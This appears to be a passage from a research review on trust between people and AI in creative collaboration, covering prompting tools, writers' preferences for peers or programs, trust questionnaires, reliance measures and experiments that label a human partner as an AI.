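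The system Wen and colleagues tested uses a similar calculation, but illustrates each possible answer with a picture. They found that the calculation usually did better than letting a language model choose its own questions, though often by a narrow margin. In the experiments by Hahn and colleagues, however, the best prototype was a language model that received only the conversation so far and some principles for asking good questions. The prototype that used the calculation sometimes asked needless questions, such as whether the picture should include a cake that the prompt had already mentioned.

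In both papers, asking the user questions worked better than not asking. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, automatic rewriting without questions improved little on the user's original prompt, because it could not uncover preferences that the prompt left out.

There is less evidence from real users. Hahn and colleagues generated their conversations with simulated users, then showed descriptions of the features to 143 people who regularly used image generators. About 91% thought clarifying questions might help, but that figure includes the 31.5% who chose only "could help", and none of the respondents had tried the feature.

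Wen and colleagues tested their system with 128 people. Half answered its visual questions and half wrote their own prompts, for up to 15 minutes. Those who answered questions rated the match between the pictures and their intentions 19.8% higher, with no significant difference in workload. But they considered only about 53% of the questions useful, and some wanted to be able to skip or undo them.

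In one session, a 21-word description of a bedroom grew into a 160-word prompt over six rounds, with pastel murals and pop art that the participant had not originally mentioned. It's unclear whether the questions uncovered these preferences or created them. Participants chose "Other" for fewer than 5% of the visual questions, perhaps because the options were good or because typing an alternative was too much effort. Human partners also influence each other's taste, but Ines would know which ideas had come from Karl.

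### What a human partner adds

In some ways these tools are better equipped than a second designer. Before writing a prompt, Wen and colleagues' system has a language model list guidelines for the specific image generator, whereas the stage designers had no such list for Midjourney.

But the tools are designed for one user with one set of preferences. If Ines and Karl took turns choosing columns in PASTA, and she kept choosing rain while he kept choosing lanterns, the system would treat their choices as those of a single, rather inconsistent person and could not point out that they disagreed. Karl can point this out because he has his own idea of the poster. He can also tell Ines that she is wrong about a finished picture, as P14 did when P13 was ready to dismiss a whole set, while the tools here leave that judgement to the user.

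*Human–AI Interaction as a Catalyst for Interdisciplinary Co-Creation* describes a similar division of work in a university course for design and non-design students. The students used text-based AI to refine prompts and image generators to visualise early ideas, but they still had plenty to decide as a group, and they discussed and negotiated over the pictures. The design students concentrated on interpreting the AI's concepts and turning them into feasible products.

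These studies compare prompting tools against less rewriting, no coach, another AI system or a person working alone. None directly compares a tool with a human co-prompter. Wen and colleagues liken their system to an experienced human interviewer but did not test it against one. The coaching experiments come closest to measuring trust, but their questions covered the system as a whole, so the results can't separate trust in the coach's advice from trust in the image generator.

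The stage-design study did not compare a human's recommendation with an AI's. That comparison would also work for changes to a prompt. If the task were to reproduce a target image, as in the first experiment by Jahani and colleagues, researchers could also check whether the writer had accepted the right changes.

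## Why creative writers turn to a peer or to a program

A prompting tool replaces only a small part of what a human partner does. Writers stuck on a story or poem have a broader choice, because they can show it to a friend, ask an editor or open a program that continues the text. Gero, Long and Chilton (2023), in *Social Dynamics of AI Support in Creative Writing*, interviewed 20 creative writers about when and why they would choose a computer over a peer or mentor. Many of their answers concerned their aims, their authorship and the discomfort of showing unfinished work, which don't depend on how often a partner is right.

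### Imagining a program as good as a peer

The interviews took place between March and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and lasted about an hour each. The writers included poets, novelists, essayists, a science journalist and a television comedy writer. Six had a master's degree in creative writing, but most wrote outside their main job. Another six used SudoWrite, a commercial tool built on a large language model that can continue a scene, rewrite a passage or suggest plot points.

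The other 14 mostly answered questions about imaginary tools. Would they use a program that could suggest revisions, or finish a piece, at the level of a peer? Their answers are predictions, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. But the question also asked them to assume that the program was competent, so anyone who still refused presumably had another reason. (Not everyone accepted the assumption. Several doubted that a computer could be creative at all.)

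Gero and colleagues sorted what writers told them into three groups: what help the writers wanted, how they saw the possible helper, and what they valued about writing.

### Feedback from people, sentences from programs

The writers wanted help with planning, getting words onto the page, reviewing a draft and staying motivated. All of them found it hard to get words onto the page, but none asked other people for help with that. They used a thesaurus, a standing desk or, in some cases, a program. They looked to other people mostly for feedback, and nobody described having another person write for them. A writer can get her next sentence from SudoWrite and her criticism from a friend without choosing one over the other, because she uses them for different tasks, as the stage designers did with Midjourney and each other.

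When a person and a program could do the same job, availability affected which one writers turned to. Many writers felt they were imposing when they asked people for feedback, and one was comfortable asking only if she could return the favour. An essayist could imagine giving a computer requests that seemed "too mundane" to take up anyone's time. A fantasy novelist liked being able to try an idea on SudoWrite in the middle of the night. The science journalist had less need for an always-available reader because his partner read his drafts. He thought a program that responded as his peers did would be uninteresting, and wanted one that offered something they couldn't.

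The writers also chose helpers for their perspectives. One fiction writer sent stories to her brother when she wanted to know how another Indian person would read them, and sent stories about girlhood to a friend who also wrote about it. The fantasy novelist knew some of his readers so well that he could take a particular person's dislike as a sign that he was on the right track. SudoWrite users similarly learned its strengths and weaknesses. A mystery novelist, for example, found it excellent at description and terrible at humour.

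### Four things that writers called trust

Trust was the third factor that shaped how writers saw a helper. In these interviews, it covered privacy, vulnerability, knowledge of the writer's work and respect for expertise. A helper can do well on some of these and badly on others.

Privacy can be a reason to choose a program over a peer. One poet said that sharing her work meant showing someone "a very deep inner part" of her mind, and that she might not be ready to show a person something extremely sensitive. Gero and colleagues suggest that a computer could be a useful intermediate step. However, this would mainly keep her work private from people she knows, since commercial AI tools usually send the text to a company's servers.

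Feeling vulnerable can also lead a writer to choose a program. Another poet sometimes waited days before reading comments on a poem she cared about deeply. The essayist with the mundane requests thought she would feel less self-conscious with a computer because she would have no social relationship to worry about. That gave her a reason to prefer the AI, but it isn't greater trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because she expected to be less vulnerable. She could be comfortable showing a program a terrible draft and still have a low opinion of its judgement.

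Familiarity with a writer's earlier work favoured people over programs, at least in 2022. One non-fiction writer gave more weight to comments from someone who had read a lot of his work, even when he disliked the comments. Respect for expertise often favoured people too. One poet sent her manuscript to a press's editor-in-chief because he had worked on so many books. Respect for expertise is the closest of the four to cognitive trust, and a more capable AI could earn it most easily.

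The same writer might therefore show a first draft to a program and the final draft to an editor. Gero and colleagues expected writers to use computers in this way, before turning to people for help.

Professionals who have to work together may also want an AI for social reasons. One stage designer was glad that nobody had to worry about its feelings. *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) used interviews and design sessions to study ten narrative writers and ten visual designers in the South Korean games industry. It concluded that an AI working between colleagues could reduce the psychological burden of dealing with people from a different background. But the creators worried that they would talk to each other less, and that using the AI might damage their reputations.

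### Whose intention, and whose voice

The writers Gero and colleagues interviewed valued helpers who understood what they were trying to do. One said that a computer can see only what you have written, not what you want to say. Human readers often missed the point too, and some writers had to explain their aims to get useful feedback. Another writer saw a computer's lack of creative vision as an advantage, because it would be easier to stick to her own. A human partner's intentions can help or get in the way. For example, Karl understands why Ines wants a poster that feels like the harbour, but he also wants it to include lanterns.

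None of the 20 writers wanted a helper, human or computer, to lead or even share the lead, so their refusal to let an AI take charge is weak evidence that they prefer people. They were also thinking of work that would be theirs alone. Two people writing a prompt together have usually agreed to share control, so they may give each other authority that a novelist would not give a friend.

The writers worried about authenticity with help from both people and programs. One historical novelist believed readers would notice if he used a computer, and he objected to ghostwriters for the same reason. But the mystery novelist's test readers never noticed when she started using SudoWrite, and some praised phrases it had written.

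Others worried that just seeing a suggestion would make alternatives harder to imagine. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers some support for this. One participant, writing with an AI that favoured one side of an issue, said its suggestion "kinda convinced me" that there were more cons than pros. The participant then began thinking less about the pros, though a persuasive friend might have had the same effect.

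Writers also disagreed about which parts of the work had to be their own. A poet said letting a computer write her ending would feel like cheating, while others were eager for help with endings. One novelist felt more like a writer when he got through writer's block himself, and would not ask anyone or anything for help with it.

The fiction writer with the helpful brother showed the clearest preference for a person. She felt that writing he had influenced had "more of me in it" than writing influenced by a computer would, perhaps because of their relationship. This sounds like McAllister's affective trust. If she is right about herself, she would welcome a suggestion more from her brother than the same suggestion from a program, however good. But she was only imagining the program, and the SudoWrite users tended to worry less about authenticity. Using the tool may have reassured them, or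 people with few such worries may have been more likely to sign up.

### What regular users do

Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *From Pen to Prompt*, studied 18 writers who already used AI in their work, most of them for a year or more. Each 90-minute interview, held between November 2023 and July 2024, included about half an hour in which the writer worked on a current project and explained what they were doing. Almost all had used ChatGPT, and many also used Claude or tools made for fiction. The study is better evidence of behaviour than answers about imaginary programs, but it leaves out writers who tried AI and gave it up.

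These writers tended to write without AI when they knew what they wanted to say, and to use it when they didn't. Few of them needed to trust its competence to find it useful. One poet and lyricist had "a very low standard/expectation" for what the AI produced, and usually worked from what it offered. Bad suggestions helped several of them by showing what to avoid. A short-story writer who refused to use whole sentences from an AI wished for smaller, less fluent models that would produce "wackier text".

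Writers' sense of ownership depended on which part of the work the AI had supplied. One novelist felt that a story was their own because they had come up with the premise, even though the AI had written the words. The novelist later let an AI create the main plot of a book in an unfamiliar genre, felt less ownership of it, and used less AI on the next project.

The writers described the AI as an assistant, an actor taking direction, a junior writer, an editor, a muse or a tool, and their view could change within a single session. Seeing the AI as more like a person can make a writer less willing to use its work. One essayist treated ChatGPT as a human being, felt unable to credit it properly, and so refused to use any of its lines.

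Sometimes the AI took a job that might have gone to a person. A novelist with carpal tunnel syndrome considered hiring a co-author or ghostwriter, but began using AI to write the prose of first drafts instead. The choice had more to do with being able to write again than with whether a person or an AI had better judgement.

### A program that imitates the writer

If writers trust people who know their work, they might also place some trust in an AI that has learned their style. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 19 professional writers in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*. Each writer wrote two passages of about 200 words with GPT-4, which suggested sentences on request. In one session, the researchers gave the model a sample of the writer's work to imitate. The order was random, and the writers didn't know at first how the two sessions differed.

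Most writers preferred the personalised version. One compared it to "a partner that energizes you", and the ordinary version to someone whose many suggestions you don't really like. Some worried that they would accept more from an AI that sounded like them, but the logs showed no significant difference between the versions in how often writers asked for suggestions or in the share they accepted. The study therefore found no evidence that a greater feeling of partnership increased reliance, though with so few writers and such short passages it could have missed a modest effect. The researchers revealed which version was personalised before the interviews ended, which may have influenced some of the praise.

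Most of the 19 writers considered AI-assisted writing authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contribution by "content gatekeeping", or deciding what went into the text, rather than by word count. A writer could therefore accept a sentence from the AI and still feel that the passage was their own.

Imitation can also weaken a writer's sense of ownership. A program can apparently make writers uncomfortable by matching their voice too well or by missing it. The novelist with carpal tunnel syndrome attributed 30% to 35% of the work to the AI, partly because it copied the novelist's style so well. In *TombWriter* (2026), a study of five people writing stories with an AI, all five said they owned the result, but several distinguished owning a story from hearing their own voice in it. One found the prose so obviously AI-written that they hardly wanted to own it.

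A 200-word sample also reveals much less about a writer than a long friendship does. It can give GPT-4 examples of how she builds sentences, but probably not the reason she abandoned her last novel. Many of the professionals wanted the AI to help with research or give feedback rather than supply text.

### Feeling more capable next to an AI

Another possible cause of the essayist's lack of self-consciousness is that people expect less of an AI's creative work and so feel better about their own. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports seven main experiments run between June 2024 and February 2025, each with about 400 or 800 people recruited online. Everyone in a given comparison saw the same piece of work, such as a joke, a drawing or a little-known poem by Robert Frost. Some were told that an AI had made it, and others that another survey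 participant had. Both groups then rated the creator's ability and their own ability to do better.

| Work shown | Higher confidence with the AI label (Cohen's d) | Lower rating of the creator with the AI label (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Drawing | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Poem | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Story | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Cartoon caption | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Weak or strong cartoon caption | 0.24 | 0.43 |
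| Story, second test | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Factual paragraph | No difference | 0.12, not significant |

The AI label made people more confident about every kind of creative work, but not about a factual paragraph on rain. It could also affect what they did, as 23.5% of readers who thought an AI had written the story were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. People who had seen the AI-labelled cartoon caption rated their own captions more highly, but three judges who didn't know which label each person had seen found no difference in how funny the captions were.

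The work itself affected confidence more than the AI label did. In the experiment with weak and strong captions, seeing the weak caption raised confidence by 0.85 standard deviations, while the AI label raised it by 0.24.

These experiments isolate the effect of the label well, but they provide little evidence about how people choose a partner. Nobody received any help, and the human creator was an anonymous stranger, not a brother or a trusted editor. The results do suggest that a low opinion of AI can make people more comfortable with it. This comfort may not last as opinions change. In two further experiments, people felt less confident when Reich and Teeny described the creator, whether human or AI, as more emotionally deep or more authentic. One poet had already told Gero and colleagues that it would bruise her ego if a computer found a great ending for a poem she couldn't finish.

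### Good enough but still unwanted

Some objections to AI are about competence. A writer who tried the storytelling tool in *Fabula* (2026) complained that reviewing its "amateur-level material" took longer than writing a scene from scratch. Better prose would resolve that complaint, but it would not satisfy the poet who thinks a computer-written ending is cheating, and it might even increase the temptation to use one.

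In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. AI models did the same task, and the writers judged pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI's passage in 62% of cases.

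The researchers then told 21 of the writers what they had chosen. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the result. They may have always cared about intention but never needed to separate it from quality, or they may have looked for a new reason to prefer human work once the old one had failed. Interviews held after such an unpleasant surprise can't show which explanation is right. The task also favoured the AI, because imitating a famous author leaves little room for a writer's own intentions.

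A better test is to follow the same people for years, as *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) did with Chinese digital painters. Over five years, they revised their judgements of AI as it became more capable, but authorship, labour and copyright remained boundaries. According to *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), which also covers five years, painters' ethical concerns grew as the tools spread. If competence had been the only problem, those concerns should have faded as AI improved. Copyright and labour are not quite matters of authenticity, though. A painter who objects that a company trained its model on other people's pictures without permission is judging the company's integrity, and might object just as strongly to a human assistant who traced those pictures.

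Writers who reject an AI's contribution sometimes rely on themselves rather than on another person. The writers in *Beyond Compliance* (2026) accepted AI for "technical" tasks, such as answering a question about something that already exists. For new ideas, they expected to draw on self-reflection and real-life experience, which one called "truer to yourself".

How much this matters seems to depend on the person and the task. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing about gratitude with AI help, only 8% raised concerns about authenticity and voice, though one person refused to use the tool because the text might be meaningful. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) cites research by He in which AI use reduced experts' sense of ownership and agency more than novices', probably because it displaced skills the experts had built their identities on.

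People who earn a living from creative work can't always act on these preferences. Most of the 378 professional visual artists surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly opposed using generative AI, and they had various ways of refusing it. They also reported pressure from clients, bosses and peers to use it, so an artist's use of AI may reflect a client's demands more than the artist's trust in it.

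## How trust in an AI teammate is measured

The stage designers and writers said a good deal about trust, but none of them measured it numerically. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available measures into three groups: what people say they think of a partner, what they do with the partner's advice, and signals recorded from their bodies.

Bodily signals are the hardest to interpret. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, mention gaze length and pupil size as possible signs of trust in a machine. But pupils also widen in dim light, and Ines might stare at an AI's picture because she loves it or because she has noticed that one of the boats has no hull. Most researchers use questionnaires instead. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89%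 of publications measuring trust in AI use them.

### Questionnaires about colleagues

People answer McAllister's questionnaire about one particular colleague. They rate eleven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six concern cognitive trust, such as whether the colleague works with "professionalism and dedication". Five concern affective trust, such as whether both people would "feel a sense of loss" if one of them were transferred. Averaging each group separately gives one score for each kind of trust, so Ines might give Karl 5.5 for cognitive trust and 6.2 for affective trust.

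The cognitive statements work reasonably well for an AI, but the affective ones don't. If Ines disagrees that she and the AI would both feel a loss, she may mean that she doesn't feel close to it, or only that the statement makes no sense for software. She marks a 1 in both cases, so the AI scores lower than Karl even before the work starts.

The affective scale has problems even when it measures trust between people. Legood and colleagues concluded from a 2023 critical review and meta-analysis that researchers should stop using it, because it does not adequately separate affective from cognitive trust. The distinction between the two remains popular. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) bases a new questionnaire on it, and argues that a questionnaire must also reflect the risks of language models, such as fluent text that misleads.

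Other questionnaires measure trust in a whole group. Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner used one in 1998 to study teams whose members lived in different countries and worked together online. These questionnaires produce one score for the team, which is useful for studying team trust. In a mixed team, though, a middle score could mean that Ines trusts both partners moderately, or that she trusts Karl completely and the AI hardly at all. She might also leave the AI out when she thinks about "the group".

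Humansystems' *Trust Scale Validation* (2006), a report for the Canadian defence research agency, uses separate scales for trust in the team and trust in its leader. In an earlier test, the statements about benevolence, integrity and predictability had worked well, but those about competence needed rewriting.

### Questionnaires about machines

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in machines is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They grouped words that people associate with such trust and turned them into twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive".

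Some researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 5 becomes a 3, and average all twelve ratings. Others average trust and distrust separately. Suppose Ines is confident in an image generator's colours but suspicious of where it learned them, and she marks 5 for every statement. Her single score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12, or about 4.2. Karl has no opinion and marks 4 throughout, so his single score is 4.0. These scores are almost identical, but the separate averages at least show that Ines has stronger feelings in both directions.

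Scharowski and colleagues tested whether people's answers fit better on a single scale from distrust to trust or on two separate scales. They showed 1,485 people videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot, with good and bad behavior shown for each. In the bad example, the chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The single-scale model fitted the answers poorly. The two-scale model fitted better, though it still missed one of the cut-offs the researchers had set. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, so they usually moved in opposite directions, but not always.

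Positive emotions correlated moderately with trust (0.41) but only weakly with distrust (−0.17). If trust and distrust were two ends of one scale, the two correlations should have been about the same size. This gives some reason to think that trust and distrust differ by more than people's tendency to respond differently to negative wording on any topic.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found the same two clusters of answers but still averaged all the answers into one score. In their first test, 270 people each read a short story about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app that had worked well or badly. Scores for the good and bad versions differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, so the questionnaire can distinguish a good system from a bad one. People's general readiness to trust other people had no significant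 correlation with their scores. A study that compares human and AI partners should therefore measure both readiness to trust people and readiness to trust AI. The researchers also made a three-statement version, because twelve questions are too disruptive in the middle of a task.

This questionnaire makes it hard to tell why people trust one partner more than another. Two of its statements are "The system is dependable" and "The system is reliable", so if perceived reliability predicts trust, that is partly because the trust score already includes it. Another statement, "I am familiar with the system", would raise the score of someone who uses Midjourney heavily but strongly dislikes it.

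Researchers also reword trust questionnaires to suit their studies. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, and say that few then check whether the questionnaire still works. Replacing "the system" with "the AI" is probably harmless. Replacing it with a teammate's name is a bigger change, because a participant may hesitate to agree with an accusation such as "Karl is deceptive."

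Newer questionnaires are designed specifically for AI. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used eleven statements that Choung and colleagues published in 2023, based on the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model. Ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so people hardly distinguished an AI that means well from one that has principles. The researchers merged the two into "human-like trust" and kept "functionality trust" separate. If a study reports separate findings on an AI's benevolence and integrity, both may therefore reflect the same judgment.

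A researcher can compare two partners by subtracting one rating from the other. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) did this for health information. People rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel using a language model and a traditional search tool for the same task, and the difference showed which they preferred. If Ines rated Karl 6 and the AI 4 on a different scale, the difference would be 2 in Karl's favour. Ratings of 3 and 1 would give the same result, so the difference doesn't show how high the ratings were. This method also assumes that a statement means the same thing about a person as about a machine, which is doubtful for a statement like "has integrity".

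### How far advice moves an answer

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of wording. When an answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose Ines thinks the festival needs 40 posters. The AI advises 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 posters that separated her from the AI, so the weight is 15 / 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she split the difference. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their review, which would turn 0.75 into 1.33.)

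If the AI had also said 40, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers can't use it when the two agree from the start. If Ines had lowered her estimate to 35 after the advice, the weight would be −0.25, and researchers would have to decide how to handle the negative value. The measure also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. If the festival needed only 40 posters, a weight of 0.75 would mean that the AI's advice had led Ines to an expensive overestimate.

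The same test can show whether the label "AI" matters. An experimenter could tell half the participants that the number 60 came from "Karl" and the other half that it came from "an AI", then compare the average weights.

### Right advice and wrong advice

People can't partly follow advice on many decisions, so researchers count how often they follow it instead. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was how many final decisions were correct, which doesn't show whether the AI influenced those decisions. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether they were right to follow it.

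The studies also disagreed about what counts as appropriate reliance. Ten looked only at whether the person ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose Ines wrongly thinks a photograph of the harbour was taken before the pier was built, the AI makes the same mistake, and she keeps her answer. By this method she has over-relied on the AI, even though she would have given the same wrong answer without it.

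Another ten used a method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. (The remaining two studies examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed people's decisions.) Say Ines dates a large set of photographs as before or after the pier. She answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. Only the photographs on which they first disagreed count towards the two ratios:

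| Ratio | Ines's first answer | AI's advice | What she should do | How often she did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong | Right | Switch | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right | Wrong | Refuse | 7 of 10, or 70% |

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both necessary because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations were associated with higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also reports results separately for right and wrong AI advice, and found that people overruled wrong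 advice only about 40% of the time.

Disagreements of each kind may be rare, so each ratio may be based on few cases. With ten cases, Ines's 70% has a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 89%, and one different decision would change it by ten percentage points. Her two ratios are not enough evidence to conclude that she is better at refusing than at switching.

The method also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, a step that 20 of the 22 studies included. Designers rarely work that way. Ines, for example, often has no opinion about an image until she has seen it. Of the 22 studies, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI, so their participants may have had little reason to care about the result.

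### Handing over and checking

Delegation comes closest to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because the person accepts being vulnerable without monitoring the partner. An experimenter could let Ines decide, before she sees any results, whether to choose each picture herself, leave it to Karl or leave it to the AI, and then measure the share of choices she gives to each. This measure fails when she is tired or thinks the choice is unimportant, because she may then delegate to whichever partner is most convenient.

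An easier substitute is to ask people whether they would use the same adviser again. This records an intention, which people can state without risking anything.

Less checking should indicate more trust, and McAllister's study offers some evidence for this. The managers he surveyed also rated how closely they monitored a colleague and how much they guarded against being let down. He could not statistically distinguish these answers from a lack of cognitive trust, so he dropped them from the analysis. These were self-reports, though, and nobody counted how often the managers actually checked.

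Researchers also need to be careful when counting how often people actually check an AI's answers, because people look further into them for different reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who consulted the evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. If researchers counted both as "checks", the two tendencies might cancel out. Ines would also proofread the festival date on a poster no matter who had typed it, because a wrong date would ruin the whole print run.

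### Why answers and actions disagree

The same study compared how much people said they relied on the AI with what they did. People who reported relying on it more followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, and about 7% of the variation in their use of the AI's explanations.

By contrast, McGrath, Lack and colleagues found that trust scores and a few other factors explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to follow an AI. Different tasks and questionnaires may explain some of the gap. But people in that study had only read about the system, and they rated their trust and their intentions one after the other on a single form, which makes it easy to give consistent answers.

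There are good reasons to expect reported trust and reliance to differ. A questionnaire usually covers the system as a whole, whereas each piece of advice concerns one case. Ines may think an AI is excellent in general and still reject its advice about the pier, because her grandfather helped to build it. Her confidence in her own knowledge reduces her reliance on the AI without changing her opinion of it. Time pressure can make her rely on the AI without trusting it, as when she sent its choice to the printer.

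People also understand the questions differently. Webb and Hunt describe research in which people had different ideas of what a robot is and gave the same words different meanings. One person may call an image generator "reliable" because it never crashes, and another because it draws what they asked for. Researchers can reduce this problem by defining the terms beforehand, though this risks telling people what to think.

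A disagreement between self-reported trust and behavior does not show that either measure is wrong. If people say they trust a human partner more but follow both partners equally, labeling a partner as human or AI may affect their opinions but not their decisions. Reporting only one of these findings as "trust" would be a mistake.

### Trust in whom

A trust measure must also specify who or what is being trusted. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) used the same three statements for each partner. In its simulation, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser who sometimes missed an invalid choice, and 109 of them also had an AI there to catch mistakes. Everyone rated the adviser on statements such as "I can trust the information presented by the advisor", and those 109 also rated the AI, as well as the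 adviser and AI as a pair.

Separate ratings showed that the adviser's mistakes lowered trust in the adviser but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. A single question about "the advice" would have combined the two. The AI in this simulation never made a mistake, so the study can't show whether people would have judged its mistakes as strictly.

Many papers are less clear about whom they mean. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) audited 86 papers on human-AI teams and similar arrangements, chosen from a list of 419. Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 appeared to be direct evidence about people working with AI. After reading the full texts, the researchers removed 36 papers from that group and added four others. Some of the 36 were reviews or theory, some offered only indirect evidence, and eight did not describe the arrangement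 of people clearly enough to classify.

Terms such as "teamwork" and "collaboration" were a poor guide to whether a paper studied one person with one AI or several people with an AI. Of the 27 papers about one person, 14 used such terms to describe their results, as did 20 of the 23 papers about several people. In one of the audit's examples, doctors each examined videos of the gut with AI support. That study is good evidence about taking an AI's advice but provides no direct evidence about trust among doctors. In another, doctors and nurses worked in groups of four with an AI, which made it possible to observe how colleagues dealt with one another.

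Shi and colleagues therefore want every study to state whether it measures trust in the AI, a human teammate, the mixed team or the organisation that uses the system. They also found that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Who can see it can change what a behavioural measure means. If Karl is watching when Ines rejects the AI's suggestion, she may be trying to impress him, like the programming student who did not want to look reliant on AI.

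The researchers chose their papers to cover varied arrangements, so the counts don't show how common these problems are across the field. The papers were also hard to classify. Two of the coders agreed on the arrangement of people in only 9 of the 16 papers they could compare, and a lead researcher then settled the differences.

Language models did not reliably identify the arrangement from titles and abstracts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each classified the papers twice, and all four attempts agreed on the arrangement for 59 papers. For 20 of those, the final label, based on the full text, was different. Human readers might also disagree about some of the 20. Still, anyone who collects studies of "trust in AI teammates" by reading abstracts will probably compare different things.

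### When no answer is correct

None of the ratios in the table can be calculated when a choice is a matter of taste. Raees and Papangelis describe measures for generative AI as highly underexplored, partly because people no longer just accept or reject an output. They can keep half a sentence, change the colour of a boat, or use a bad suggestion to work out what they don't want.

The weight of advice can still be used in a modified form, because it doesn't need a correct answer. Ines could rate the dawn picture from 0 to 100, hear a partner's rating, and then rate it again. If she starts at 40, the partner says 60 and she ends at 55, the weight is 0.75, as it was for the posters. The weight measures how far the partner influenced her taste.

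Researchers can also let people choose their adviser. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers that agree with them about the decision, the reasons or both. It uses personal and moral questions, which often have no single correct answer either. For the poster, two advisers might share Ines's preference for dawn, one because the light is cheerful and the other because dark pictures print badly. Adding a human adviser would bring the method close to measuring whether people take human or AI judgement more seriously.

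A researcher could measure trust in shared writing by recording whose edits survive. Suppose 12 of Karl's 18 proposed changes to a prompt remain in the final version (67%), compared with 8 of the AI's 24 (33%). Karl may have had better ideas, so a careful experimenter would prepare all the edits in advance and randomly present each one as Karl's or the AI's. Edits can also survive because nobody paid attention to them. In the product-design teams that received a language model late, some of its text reached the final submission without anyone mentioning it in the team's chat.

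Counting requests for second opinions avoids part of this problem, because asking for one is deliberate. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied how second opinions affect decisions people make with AI advice. In a creative task, the researcher could count how often a person asks a human partner about the AI's suggestions, and how often they ask the AI about the partner's. If Ines asks Karl about 12 of the AI's 30 suggestions but asks the AI about only 3 of Karl's 30, she seeks a second opinion on 40% of the AI's ideas and 10% of his.

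Han and colleagues could have counted such requests in the stage-design workshop, but only those made to human partners, because Midjourney couldn't give opinions. Even a count that included requests to the AI would need some interpretation. Ines might take the AI's ideas to Karl because she doubts the AI, because she values his judgment, or because it's his poster too. An experimenter could separate out the last reason by giving some participants sole responsibility for the poster and seeing whether they still asked.

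## Experiments that compare human and AI teammates

Georganta and Ulfert tried twice to isolate the effect of the label "AI" in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they had results. Other researchers have given people real AI teammates, which is more realistic but often makes it harder to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the teammate's behaviour.

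### A human partner called an AI

In Study 1, 247 pairs from a German university planned a fitness app by text chat. One person was the designer and the other the software developer. They chose six features, such as how often the app should send reminders, for students and another six for people over 65. Each choice had three options, one of which was right. Each partner had information the other lacked, so they needed to talk.

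Every software developer first practised writing the way people might expect a chatbot to, including sticking to the facts and avoiding emotions. The researchers then told just under half of the pairs that the software developer was an AI. The developer was always a person, making this a Wizard of Oz study, and the label should have been the only difference between the two groups.

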